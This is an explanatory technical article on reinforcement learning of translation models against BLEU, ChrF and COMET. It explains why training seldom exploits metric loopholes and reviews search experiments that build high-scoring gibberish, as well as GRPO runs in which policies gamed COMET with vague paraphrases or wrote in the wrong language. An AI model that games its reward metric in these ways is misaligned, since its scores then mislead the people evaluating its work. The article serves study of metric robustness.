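# Why reinforcement learning on text metrics often fails to find the metric's loopholes

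## Policy-gradient training, BLEU and what a loophole is

Reinforcement learning on text metrics trains models that write text, such as translation systems, image captioners and summarizers. The model writes an output, an automatic metric scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. In machine translation the usual metric has been BLEU, which counts the word sequences that an output shares with a reference, a human translation of the same sentence. BLEU is crude enough that gibberish can score well. Yet translation models trained since 2015 to raise BLEU have usually improved their scores a little and kept writing normal sentences.

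That result is surprising given Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) traces a decade of AI safety research on this problem back to the law. If the law applied to BLEU without qualification, translators trained on BLEU should have drifted into nonsense.

### How a translation model writes, and why BLEU is hard to train on

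A neural translation model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network takes in the source sentence and the tokens written so far, and computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax function turns the logits $\theta_i$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}$$

The program picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw, appends it, and repeats until an end-of-sentence symbol appears. The vocabulary in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) held 30,715 tokens. The probability of a whole translation is the product of its token probabilities, a factorization that *Neural Machine Translation* (Stahlberg, 2019) describes as common to all neural translation models. The model therefore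 defines a probability distribution over all possible outputs for a given input. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a distribution a policy.

Ordinary training uses pairs of source sentences and human translations. At each position, the procedure feeds the network the human translator's preceding words and adjusts the weights to make the translator's next word more probable. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) criticized this method for two reasons. First, the model continues only from the translator's words in training but from its own words in use, so one bad word can lead to more. They called this mismatch exposure bias. Second, the training loss scores single words, while researchers judge the finished system by BLEU on whole texts.

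BLEU cannot simply replace the usual loss, because gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the weights. BLEU depends on which tokens the model outputs, and a very small change in the weights either leaves those tokens the same or swaps one for another.

### Expected reward and the REINFORCE update

The way round this is to treat the score as a reward and to maximize its average over everything the policy might write:

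$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(y)\,]$$

Here $x$ is the source sentence, $y$ an output, $\theta$ now stands for all the weights of the model, and $r(y)$ is the reward, for instance the BLEU score of $y$ against the reference. The reward itself may jump about, but the probabilities move smoothly with the weights, so the average has a gradient. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, estimates this gradient from $k$ sampled outputs:

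$$\Delta\theta \propto \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \big(r(y_i) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_i)$$

The baseline $b$ estimates the usual reward and makes the updates less noisy without changing which weights are best. Methods of this family are called policy-gradient methods.

As a toy example of one update, suppose the policy has written "the talks would" and gives "start" a probability of 0.60, "resume" 0.30 and "begin" 0.10. The program samples "resume", the policy finishes the sentence, and the output gets a reward of 0.5, which is 0.2 above the baseline of 0.3. The update raises the logit of "resume" by 0.2 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.14 and lowers the other two in proportion to their probabilities, "start" by 0.12 and "begin" by 0.02. With a step size of 1, far larger than any used in practice, the probabilities become 0.55 for "start", 0.35 for "resume" and 0.10 for "begin". A reward of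 0.1 would instead have lowered the probability of "resume". Every other token in the sampled sentence gets the same credit of 0.2, including any that made the translation worse, so only the average over many samples separates the useful tokens from the rest.

The update cannot favor an output that the policy never samples, because that output earns no reward. With about 10,000 words to choose from and sentences of 10 to 30 words, there are so many possible outputs that a policy starting from random weights almost never produces one worth rewarding. Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time from random weights. They instead started from a model already trained on human text, the initial model, and introduced REINFORCE gradually, first on the last few words of each sentence and then on earlier ones. On German–English translation, their method reached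 a BLEU score of 20.73, compared with 17.74 for ordinary training. Starting from a trained initial model has since been normal practice in translation.

Three quantities describe how a policy changes along the way. Peakiness is the share of probability that sits on the few most likely tokens; Choshen and colleagues measure it by the probability of the top token and by the total for the top ten. Entropy measures the opposite, how widely the probability spreads:

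$$H(P) = -\sum_i P(i)\ln P(i)$$

In the toy case, the entropy rises from 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) to 0.93 after the update in favor of "resume". If the program had drawn "start" with the same reward, the entropy would have fallen to 0.87. The policy draws "start" six times in ten, which may be part of why Choshen and colleagues found that REINFORCE tends to make distributions peakier.

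The KL divergence measures how far the trained policy $\pi$ has moved from the initial model $\pi_0$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. The single update towards "resume" produces a divergence of about 0.007 nats at that one token, and the divergences at each token add up over a sentence. Many training recipes subtract a multiple of this divergence from the reward, which keeps the policy close to where it started.

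Many translation researchers used a relative of REINFORCE, minimum risk training (MRT), which Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, brought into neural translation. For each source sentence their procedure samples up to 100 candidate translations, removes duplicates, adds the reference itself to the set, and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one within the set:

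$$Q(y) = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y' \in S} P_\theta(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

The procedure then minimizes the expected loss under $Q$, where the loss is negative sentence-level BLEU. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how sharp the rescaled distribution is. A candidate can gain weight in $Q$ only if other candidates in the set lose it, whereas under REINFORCE it can take probability from any output. Because the set includes the reference, the update can push the policy towards a text it would never have sampled. MRT gave good results, but Choshen and colleagues proved that it does not maximize the expected reward. In their smallest counterexample, the best value of the single parameter is 0.25, but MRT settles near 0.295.

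### BLEU on one sentence

The metric dates from 2002, when Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, offered it as a cheap stand-in for human judges. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words. For each $n$ from 1 to 4, BLEU takes the n-grams of the output and computes the fraction $p_n$ that also occur in the reference. The count is clipped: if a word occurs twice in the reference, at most two occurrences in the output can match. BLEU is the geometric mean of the four precisions times a brevity penalty, BP:

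$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases}1 & c > r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & c \le r\end{cases}$$

where $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ that of the reference. The score runs from 0 to 1, and researchers often multiply it by 100 and speak of BLEU points.

Take this reference, with capitals and punctuation left out:

> the minister said on monday that the talks would resume next week

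And suppose the model writes:

> on monday the minister said that the talks would start again next week

This is a good translation. Of its 13 words, all but "start" and "again" occur in the reference, so $p_1$ = 11/13. Seven of its 12 word pairs match ("on monday", "the minister", "minister said", "that the", "the talks", "talks would", "next week"), as do three of its 11 triples and one of its 10 four-word runs, "that the talks would". The output is longer than the reference, so the brevity penalty is 1. The BLEU score is (11/13 × 7/12 × 3/11 × 1/10)^(1/4), or 0.34.

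BLEU pays no attention to where in the sentence a match occurs. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, drew the consequence: anyone can cut an output at every word pair that fails to match and rearrange the pieces, and no match is lost. An output with $k$ words and $b$ matching pairs has $(k-b)!$ such arrangements. Their own 18-word example had at least 40,320. The sentence above falls into six pieces and so has 720, among them:

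> start next week that the talks would again on monday the minister said

The score is still 0.34. Nor do the unmatched words matter, so "purple" and "bicycle" could replace "start" and "again" at no cost. Somebody who has the reference at hand can do much better than a tie by cutting the reference itself in two and swapping the halves:

> would resume next week the minister said on monday that the talks

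| | Good translation | Same words shuffled | Reference cut and swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 11/13 | 11/13 | 12/12 |
| Pairs | 7/12 | 7/12 | 10/11 |
| Triples | 3/11 | 3/11 | 8/10 |
| Runs of four | 1/10 | 1/10 | 6/9 |
| BLEU | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.83 |

The broken sentence in the last column scores more than twice as high as the good translation. *Climbing Mount BLEU* (Smith, Hardmeier and Tiedemann, 2016) showed that a search program that has the reference can build such text for whole documents.

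Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to score a whole test corpus, and warned that its scores on individual sentences would often differ from human judgments. Reinforcement learning usually needs a reward for each sentence, and at that level changing one word can reduce BLEU to zero. If the model had written "discussions" instead of "talks", no four-word sequence would have matched the reference, and the score would have been zero. A common fix, BLEU+1, adds one to the match counts and to the totals before dividing.

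### What counts as a loophole

A loophole is a kind of output that a metric scores well above its real quality, meaning how good competent readers would judge it to be. In the translation evaluations that Callison-Burch and colleagues discuss, judges rated each sentence from 1 to 5 for fluency and separately for adequacy, which is how much of the reference's meaning it conveyed. The natural way to tell whether a score is too high is to compare the output with ordinary output that has the same score. The shuffled sentence and the good translation both get 0.34, but no reader would rate them alike, so the shuffle exploits a loophole.

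When training raises the score by really improving the outputs, readers prefer the new outputs too. Human judges are expensive, so researchers often check with a held-out metric, one not used in training. Ranzato and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind on headline writing. Training on ROUGE-2, which measures the share of the reference's word pairs that the output recovers, raised ROUGE-2 from 13.01 to 16.22, while BLEU fell from 8.16 to 5.80. A drop like this may signal a loophole but doesn't prove one, because ROUGE-2 rewards coverage while BLEU rewards precision, and a sound change of style or length can raise one and lower the other.

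Overfitting is different from exploiting a loophole. A model that has memorized the references for its training sentences scores close to 1 on those sentences, and the text is good because a human wrote it, but the advantage disappears on new sentences. A policy that has learned to use a loophole still scores high on new sentences, even though its text is bad. Testing on unseen inputs therefore exposes overfitting, but it exposes a loophole only if somebody reads the outputs or applies a second metric.

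A metric can also have loopholes that training doesn't exploit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this holds only when one of the two rewards is constant. By that standard, BLEU and nearly every other metric are hackable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, which here would be the initial model. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behavior, and hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than the 2022 definition. It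 suits the BLEU case well because it separates the loopholes in a metric from the hacking that occurs in a given training run.

The tie to a base policy also fits the evidence on BLEU's reliability. In a 2005 Arabic–English evaluation, Callison-Burch and colleagues found that BLEU accounted for most of the variation in human adequacy scores among six automatic systems of similar design ($R^2$ = 0.87). When a seventh entry, which people had partly edited by hand, was included, $R^2$ fell to 0.14. BLEU had underrated that entry, whereas a loophole would make it overrate one, but the result still shows that a correlation measured on one kind of text may not hold for another.

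### Loopholes that need the reference

The swapped sentence that scored 0.83 was easy to make because the reference was available to rearrange. A translation policy receives only the source sentence. During training, the scoring program compares the policy's output with the reference and returns a single number, so the policy could at most memorize references for its training sentences, which is overfitting. For a new sentence, it has no reference to rearrange. A good model can guess much of what a human translator would write, but if it could predict a whole reference well enough to rearrange it, it could also output the reference in the right order and score 1.

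Other loopholes exploit a general property of the output, so a policy can use them on any input without the reference. Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to block two of the most obvious, repetition and short fragments. With clipping, a string of twelve "the"s has a precision of 2/12 for single words against the reference above and zero for pairs, which makes its BLEU zero. The fragment "that the talks would" has four perfect precisions, but the brevity penalty reduces its score to 0.14 because it is only a third of the reference's length.

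BLEU+1 reopened a small loophole for short translations. Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012), in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, noticed that its smoothing raises the precisions but leaves the brevity penalty unchanged, so short translations are penalized relatively less. When they tuned systems on BLEU+1, using a ranking method older than the neural policies discussed here, the translations came out too short. A system can shorten its translations without knowing the reference. The damage was modest, however, since correcting the length gained at most 0.65 BLEU points.

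Neural metrics, which use a trained network to compute the score, can have much wider gaps of this sort. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) is named after one of them. The neural metric BLEURT gives certain outputs high scores whatever the source sentence was.

### The question and four candidate answers

BLEU has loopholes, and policy-gradient training raises whatever reward its designers choose. Why, then, does training on BLEU so seldom end in high-scoring nonsense? The research offers four explanations, and more than one of them may be true at once:

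- The optimization is weak, and the runs end long before the policy gets anywhere near the outputs that score best.
- The policy samples almost only outputs that the initial model already finds likely, so it never draws the strange ones and never earns a reward for them.
- The training recipe ties the policy to the initial model, through a KL penalty, a loss that mixes in ordinary training, or early stopping.
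- Many of BLEU's loopholes are open only to someone who can see the reference, and on a new sentence the policy cannot.

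## Searching directly for high scores: what hill climbing and a genetic algorithm found

If policy-gradient training misses BLEU's loopholes because it is a weak optimizer, a stronger one should find them. The simplest strong optimizer uses no policy. It starts from a finished translation, changes the words directly, and keeps whatever raises the score. It needs no gradient, can try texts that no model would write, and can run for millions of steps. Two groups have run such searches on translation metrics. The second group also searched without access to the reference translation, just as a trained policy has no reference when it translates a new sentence.

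### Hill climbing with the reference

Smith and colleagues used a phrase-based system, the kind of translator that neural networks were then replacing. It splits the source sentence into short phrases, takes an English version of each from a large table, and puts them in order. It normally chooses between possible results using a model score, which is a weighted sum of several features, including a language model's estimate of how natural the English is. They trained the system on 1.5 million German–English sentence pairs from the European Parliament and translated 3,052 sentences of news text from 52 documents.

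They then set the weights of all the usual features to zero and continued with BLEU alone. At each step the program made one random change to a document. It chose another translation for a phrase, swapped two phrases, moved a run of phrases, or redrew the phrase boundaries. It kept the change only if the document's BLEU score against the human reference went up. After 2^25 steps, about 34 million, the mean score had risen from 19.3 to 50.4.

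The translations had mostly got worse. Smith and colleagues compared the two versions of the first 100 sentences in random order, without knowing which was which. They preferred the original in 59 cases and the high-BLEU version in 23, and called the other 18 a tie. Sentences that got worse often got much worse, while the improvements were mostly slight. Smith and colleagues already suspected the result, and nobody outside the group checked their verdicts, but the gap between 59 and 23 is too wide to be explained by chance.

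One of their examples has this reference:

> in this sense, the measures will partially undermine the american democratic system.

The system's ordinary translation was clumsy, but a reader can work out what it means:

> in this sense, undermine these measures in the democratic system of the united states.

The search turned it into this:

> the democratic system in this sense, the measures partially undermine the american.

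Sentence-level BLEU, with punctuation marks counted as words, rises from 0.21 to 0.58. The search dropped "of the united states", which was correct but not in the reference, and joined fragments that appear in it.

The search ignored the translation system's model score, which fell as BLEU rose. A system that chose its output by model score would therefore not have picked the high-BLEU texts. For this reason, Smith and colleagues thought that a search combining BLEU with the usual features might stay among good translations.

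The starting point hardly mattered. A second run began with random phrases from the table, which scored 3.6 on average, and reached 50.2. Both runs ended with similar fragments in similarly broken sentences.

A third experiment explains why the search stopped near 50. The group replaced the human reference with a text that the program had built at random from its own phrase table. The mean score then climbed from 6.8 to 98.4, so the search had almost completely rebuilt its target. It could not rebuild the human reference because the table lacked many of the phrases, so it produced nonsense even though it had access to that reference. The reference itself is a good translation and gets the highest possible BLEU score.

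### A genetic algorithm with the reference

In *Breeding Machine Translations*, Jon and Bojar (2023) ran a more flexible search on the output of a neural Czech–English translation system, using a genetic algorithm, which improves a whole population of candidates at once. For each source sentence, they took 20 random samples from the system and 20 translations from beam search, which looks for highly probable outputs by extending several partial translations side by side. They used 50 copies of each of these 40 translations, for a population of 2,000.

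The algorithm scores every candidate with the chosen metric, which in this setting goes by the name of fitness. It then builds the next generation in three steps:

1. Selection draws candidates in groups of three and keeps the fittest of each group as a parent, so good candidates have many descendants.
2. Crossover takes one pair of parents in ten, cuts both texts at the same position and exchanges the ends.
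3. Mutation replaces a word here and there with a random one and, more rarely, adds or deletes a word.

The new words came from the other candidates, a Czech–English dictionary or a general list of English words. Jon and Bojar ran 300 generations. They used only the first 150 sentences of a news test set because the search took up to five days on one graphics card with the slowest fitness function.

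No human judged these outputs. As a check, the authors relied on several held-out metrics and trusted UniTE most, a recent neural metric from a different team than the COMET metrics they were optimizing. Higher UniTE scores are better, and they can be negative. When the fitness function was BLEU against the true reference, the results were as follows:

| Source of the output | BLEU | UniTE |
|---|---|---|
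| Most probable translation | 30.1 | 0.30 |
| Best of the 40 candidates by BLEU | 43.2 | 0.32 |
| Crossover only | 50.8 | 0.17 |
| Crossover and mutation, with words from the candidates and the dictionary | 69.5 | 0.06 |
| Crossover and mutation, with words from the English word list | 54.0 | −0.25 |

The second row is a form of best-of-n sampling, which generates many outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. It raised BLEU by 13 points and UniTE slightly, so BLEU was a passable guide to quality among texts the translation system wrote itself. BLEU became a worse guide when crossover spliced those texts together, and worse still when mutation brought in words from elsewhere. This supports the explanation that a policy avoids the metric's loopholes because it samples close to the initial model. If it samples only ordinary translations, a higher BLEU score usually means a better translation.

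The search did worse on BLEU and far worse on UniTE when it could use the whole English word list. Most of the list is useless for any given sentence, so 300 generations were not enough to find the matching words and remove the irrelevant ones. One such output contains the phrase "upthrowing diplococcoid Anglovenetian girl".

### The same search without the reference

A search without the reference needs something else to compare its candidates with. Jon and Bojar used minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which treats the model's own translations as stand-ins for what a human might have written. Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, write the rule as

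$$y^* = \arg\max_{y}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} u(y, s_j)$$

where $s_1,\dots,s_n$ are translations sampled from the model and $u$ is a metric such as BLEU. The method scores each output against every stand-in and picks the one with the best average. Usually the output must itself be one of the samples. The genetic algorithm dropped that restriction, so $y$ could be any string of words, while the original 40 candidates served as the stand-ins throughout.

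This table gives the results for four fitness functions, with ranges across the sources of new words. ChrF works like BLEU but compares runs of characters. The 2020 version of COMET is a neural metric that takes the source text, the output and a reference. The variant COMET-QE takes only the source text and the output.

| Fitness function | Outputs not among the original 40 | UniTE (0.30 at the start) |
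|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 4–9% | 0.28 to 0.29 |
| ChrF | 26–73% | 0.02 to 0.25 |
| COMET | 24–52% | 0.34 |
| COMET-QE | 99% | −0.33 to 0.03 |

The genetic algorithm raised BLEU to 69.5 when it had the reference translation, but it achieved almost nothing without the reference. For more than nine in ten sentences, it ran for 300 generations and returned one of the translations it had started with. BLEU against the true reference stayed between 29.8 and 30.0. Compared with picking the best of the 40 candidates by the same rule, the search left UniTE unchanged on 92% of sentences, lowered it on 7% and raised it on 1%. When the search used ChrF instead, it lowered UniTE on 65% of sentences.

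These figures are rough because they come from only 150 sentences. The 95% interval for the system's ordinary BLEU score runs from about 25 to 35, so differences of a few tenths of a point are not meaningful. UniTE fell to 0.06 with the reference, and to 0.02 without it under ChrF, both well below the starting value's interval of about 0.20 to 0.39.

The small gain under COMET needs more caution, because UniTE may share some of COMET's errors. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, compared neural metrics with human ratings and found that the metrics overrate MBR output, even when one neural metric picks the translation and another evaluates it. *When is more search useful?* (2026) lists this problem among its limitations, because its main experiments use COMET-22 both to choose translations and to evaluate them. Errors of this kind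 make a search look better than it is, so they can't explain the damage under ChrF and COMET-QE.

### Why the best guess under BLEU is a normal sentence

A small example shows why BLEU behaves so differently once the reference is hidden. Suppose a model considers three references equally likely:

> the minister said that the talks would resume next week
>
> the minister said that the talks would restart next week
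>
> the minister said that the negotiations would resume next week

The BLEU column in the next table gives the average score of five outputs against these three references.

| Output | Average BLEU | Average word-level F2 |
|---|---|---|
| First reference | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Second reference | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Third reference | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| First reference, cut before "would" and swapped | 0.68 | 0.93 |
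| Both alternatives listed: "the talks negotiations would resume restart" | 0.51 | 0.96 |

The first sentence scores best on BLEU because each of its choices matches two of the three references. MBR picks this kind of consensus translation, the one closest on average to everything the translator might have written. It may be a little bland, but it is a normal sentence.

The cut-and-swapped version scores lower than all three normal sentences. With a single known reference, cutting at a word pair that doesn't match the reference leaves the score unchanged. But different references fail to match in different places, so a cut that does no harm against one breaks a matching pair in another. In the example, the cut before "would" doesn't change the score against the third reference but lowers it against the other two. Even a cut that did no harm against any of them would only tie with the normal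 order, so a search that keeps only improvements would reject it.

MBR also favours consensus translations in real systems. Müller and Sennrich trained translation models on data in which some of the "translations" were copies of the source sentence. When about 10% of the data were copies, beam search returned a copy roughly half the time, while MBR did so less than 10% of the time. The copies were quite probable under the model, but they had little in common with the other samples and so got low average scores. MBR also produced fewer hallucinations, meaning fluent text unrelated to the source. These tests used a balanced version of ChrF as the metric rather than BLEU.

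Jon and Bojar similarly argue that the search stalled under BLEU because the candidate most like the others already had the best fitness, so there was no evolutionary pressure to change it. This can't be the full explanation, because the search under ChrF also compared every candidate with the same 40 texts, yet it rewrote up to 73% of the outputs.

The setup also slightly favors leaving the starting candidate unchanged. Each starting candidate is one of the 40 texts in the average, so it scores a perfect 1 against itself, and any change lowers that score. The effect is small, since changing one word of a ten-word sentence might reduce its match with the original from 1 to 0.7, which lowers the average over 40 texts by less than one BLEU point. The search still changed the candidates scored with chrF, although they started with the same advantage.

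### Why ChrF and COMET-QE still failed

The likely reason for the difference between BLEU and ChrF is recall. BLEU measures only precision, apart from its brevity penalty. ChrF combines precision $P$ with recall $R$, the share of the reference that the output covers, and Jon and Bojar used the common setting that favors recall:

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

The last column of the table applies this formula to single words, as a simplified ChrF. Here the output that lists both alternatives scores highest, because it contains every word of whichever reference is the real one, and the extra words lower the score only slightly. Listing both lowers BLEU much more, because each extra word breaks several longer matches. Real ChrF also counts longer runs of characters, so breaks lower its score too, but an inserted word disrupts only the few runs that cross its edges.

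This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits what Müller and Sennrich found when they used different metrics to choose among a model's samples, a method called minimum Bayes risk decoding. On German–French translation, the references averaged 20.2 tokens. The chosen translations averaged 20.9 tokens with recall-weighted ChrF, 19.6 with BLEU, and 18.0 with a version of ChrF that favors precision. Müller and Sennrich concluded that the method inherits the length bias of whichever metric it uses.

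The ChrF search also raised ChrF against the real references, which it had no access to, from 56.6 to 57.9. Meanwhile, BLEU fell from 30.1 to 27.1 and UniTE from 0.30 to 0.02. The search had found a real loophole that a policy could use on any sentence.

COMET-QE is a simpler case because it has no hidden part, so a search that has the source sentence can compute the final score of any output exactly. In Jon and Bojar's example, the system had correctly translated a Czech sentence as "Model was killed by chef." The search replaced this with "Model Kiranti Tarkio killed by molluscan stalkier", and the COMET-QE score more than doubled, from 0.28 to 0.64. The metric appears to reward rare words, names and spurious detail. Jon and Bojar also tried to breed advertisements for a fictitious investment company, and found ones that outscored the real translation for 13 of the 150 sentences.

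Leblond, Alayrac and colleagues at DeepMind had already made this distinction in *Machine Translation Decoding beyond Beam Search* (2021), where they call a metric privileged if it needs the reference translation and unprivileged if it doesn't. They trained networks called value functions to predict the final score of an unfinished translation, and used those predictions to help choose each next word. On BLEU and another privileged metric, none of these methods beat plain beam search, which ignores the metric. Their explanation is that predicting a BLEU score means reconstructing the hidden reference. On an unprivileged metric, several methods beat beam search.

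The unprivileged metric in those experiments compared the output with the source sentence using a multilingual language model. On English–German, human translations averaged 81.4 and ordinary beam-search output 83.4. The metric therefore scored machine translations higher than human ones even before anyone optimized against it, perhaps because, as Leblond and colleagues suggest, the machine follows the source more closely.

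### A BLEU loophole that needs no reference: length

BLEU+1 is biased towards short translations, and a system can exploit this on unseen sentences. A much simpler optimizer than a genetic algorithm found this bias. The phrase-based systems that Nakov and colleagues tuned in 2012 had a limited set of adjustable weights, and one of them, the word penalty, directly controls translation length.

When the tuner ranked candidates by BLEU+1, the smoothed score for single sentences, its translations of the tuning sets were 95 to 98% of the reference length. This was partly because BLEU+1 smooths the precision but not the brevity penalty, and partly because it scores each sentence alone. A sentence slightly longer than its reference loses points even if the document as a whole is too short, so the tuner kept each sentence slightly short, and the small deficits added up. When the same tuner used BLEU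 computed over a running collection of sentences, the length was exactly 100%.

The group also gave BLEU+1 to MIRA, a different tuning algorithm that normally gets the length right, and its translations became too short as well, at 97 to 99% of the reference length. The objective caused most of the bias, whichever optimizer they used. On new sentences, the systems tuned on BLEU+1 produced translations at 95 to 98% of the reference length.

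MBR with BLEU also produced short output, as the German–French figures show, so two quite different methods produced the same bias. A policy rewarded with smoothed sentence-level BLEU would be expected to find this kind of loophole. The effect is mild, since the sentences are only a few percent shorter and otherwise read normally.

### Newer searches

In *GAATME*, Jon and Bojar (2024) used the genetic algorithm to look for bad translations with high scores. The search again had access to the reference, and its fitness function could now subtract a fraction of other metrics' scores, which steers the search towards text that only the target metric scores highly. Jon and Bojar read 50 outputs for each metric at two settings, one without this penalty and one with the largest penalty they tried. They counted an output as adversarial if it scored higher than the original translation and contained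 a serious new error.

| Metric searched | Score before and after, no penalty | Adversarial, no penalty | Adversarial, largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 39.9 → 63.4 | 70% | 98% |
| ChrF | 64.1 → 84.8 | 78% | 96% |
| BLEURT | 0.67 → 0.82 | 78% | 76% |
| COMET-22 | 0.79 → 0.88 | 26% | 38% |
| COMET-22, reference-free version | 0.75 → 0.82 | 20% | 30% |
| UniTE | 0.12 → 0.63 | 22% | 44% |

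These human judgments, though made only by the authors, confirm what the held-out metrics suggested in 2023, that a search with access to the reference can easily fool BLEU. With the largest penalty, the final BLEU score was still 59.2, only four points lower than without the penalty, although every output now contained serious errors. BLEU therefore barely distinguishes flawed translations from gibberish at high scores.

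BLEURT did badly for another reason. It compares the output with the reference, yet the search found a string of unrelated rare words, beginning "succinimid Badajoz hootchie-kootchie cheongsam", that scored 0.85 against a reference about a hockey player's absence. That score came from a quirk of the network and depended very little on the wording of the reference.

Deguchi et al. (2026), in *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Hub Text*, searched for one fixed text that COMET would rate highly for any source sentence, similar to BLEURT's universal translations. Their text scored 79.1% on English–Japanese and 67.8% on English–German, both higher than the scores for actual translations by the model M2M100. In *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP* (2026), a similar search targeted CLIP, a network that measures how well a text fits an image. It found a single caption that CLIP scores as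 high as or higher than the human captions for many photographs.

Some weaknesses can be found without any search. *Remedy-R* (2025) tested metrics on deliberately bad translations, such as copies of the source and text in the wrong language. It reports that COMET-22 and MetricX-24, another neural metric, sometimes gave high scores to nonsense or copied text.

COMET and BLEURT use a reference, as BLEU does, but a fixed text that scores high on every sentence doesn't depend on the reference's wording.

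### From search to policy training

None of these searches trained a policy, so applying their results to policy-gradient training takes a further inference. Unless the policy memorizes the training set, it can't know which of the plausible references its output will meet, and it does best by maximizing the average:

$$y^*(x) = \arg\max_y\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,\text{BLEU}(y, z)\,]$$

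Here $p$ is the distribution of translations $z$ that human translators would write for the source sentence $x$. This is the MBR rule with human translations in place of the model's samples. If the inference is right, a perfect optimizer trained on BLEU would still write consensus translations, perhaps slightly short ones, so we don't need weak optimization to explain why the output stays normal.

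The inference also helps explain why training on BLEU usually brings only a small gain. When Jon and Bojar used BLEU to choose among the 40 candidates without the reference, the result scored 30.0, no better than the most probable translation, which scored 30.1. The same rule did help with 20 random samples alone, where the consensus translation it selected scored 28.2 and the most probable sample scored 25.5. A policy that learned to write the consensus would improve on its own random samples but would add little to what beam search already finds.

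How far this holds depends on how predictable the reference is. In translation, the source sentence fixes most of the content, so the plausible references share many words and the consensus is a real translation. If the plausible references had little in common, the safest output would be a string of common phrases that appear in many of them. A mild form of this already occurs in translation, where Müller and Sennrich found that MBR overuses frequent words and underuses rare ones. In open-ended writing, where references vary more, the argument gives much less reason to think BLEU is safe from exploitation.

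Policies in recent training runs did find loopholes that work without the reference, which supports one half of the prediction. These runs use GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples a group of outputs for each input and takes the group's average reward as the baseline. *Translation with Thought* (2026) trained a language model to translate with only COMET or its reference-free relative CometKiwi as the quality reward. The reward rose, but BLEU fell quickly as the model produced vague paraphrases and copied words from the source. The paper addressed this by adding BLEU to the reward. That makes sense if the two metrics fail in different ways, since a vague paraphrase that scores well on COMET shares few word sequences with any likely reference.

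*MO-GRPO* (2025) describes a cruder case. After training with ordinary GRPO on two rewards for English–Chinese translation, a model wrote about 70% of its outputs in a language other than Chinese. Adding a penalty for non-Chinese text to one of the rewards reduced this to 1.2%.

Testing the other half of the prediction, that training on BLEU does not lead to scrambled text even with a strong optimizer, requires training runs on BLEU itself. ChrF offers a sharper test, because the search without the reference found a loophole in it. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) already uses the ChrF score directly as the GRPO reward for translation quality in legal texts. If the argument from search also holds for training, a policy trained hard enough on recall-weighted ChrF should begin to pad its translations with alternative wordings, while one trained on BLEU should not.

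## Translation trained on BLEU and on a constant reward

In 2019 Choshen and colleagues used REINFORCE to train a German–English translation model with BLEU as the reward, then repeated the run with a reward of 1 for every output. The BLEU reward raised the test score from 30.31 to 30.73, and the constant reward, which carries no information about quality, raised it to 30.72. If the model learned so little from the BLEU reward, it is very unlikely to have learned BLEU's loopholes from it. The group built a simulation simple enough to analyze by hand to find out why the reward had so little effect.

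### A simulation with one known best token

The simulation keeps only the last layer of a translation model, a single softmax over 30,715 tokens with one adjustable logit for each. It repeatedly chooses just the next token. The starting logits came from a real translation model run on a standard development set, so the initial distribution was realistic.

The group gave a reward of 2 to one target token, 1 to the ten tokens that were most probable at the start, and 0 to all others. The ten tokens represent words that a decent model already favors, and the target represents a better word it should learn.

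Most of the conditions were easier than in real training. Each token received its own noise-free reward, so a good token was never penalized for appearing in a bad sentence. The learning rate was 0.1, compared with around 0.0001 in translation systems, because no smaller rate improved the reward.

On average over 100 runs, a target that started as the second most probable token became the most probable within 100,000 steps, but one that started third or fourth did not. The probability of a target that started below fourth place hardly changed in a million steps. A real training run samples about 100,000 tokens in each of some 30 epochs (passes through the training data), and the model already ranks the right token first about two-thirds of the time. By the group's rough estimate, that leaves a million steps in which the right token is not yet first.

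### Why a rare token rises slowly

The reason is the size of the average update. Suppose the policy samples a token, earns reward $r$ and takes one REINFORCE step without a baseline. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a softmax, the sampled token's logit rises by $\eta r(1-p)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $p$ is the token's probability. Every other token's logit falls by $\eta r$ times its own probability.

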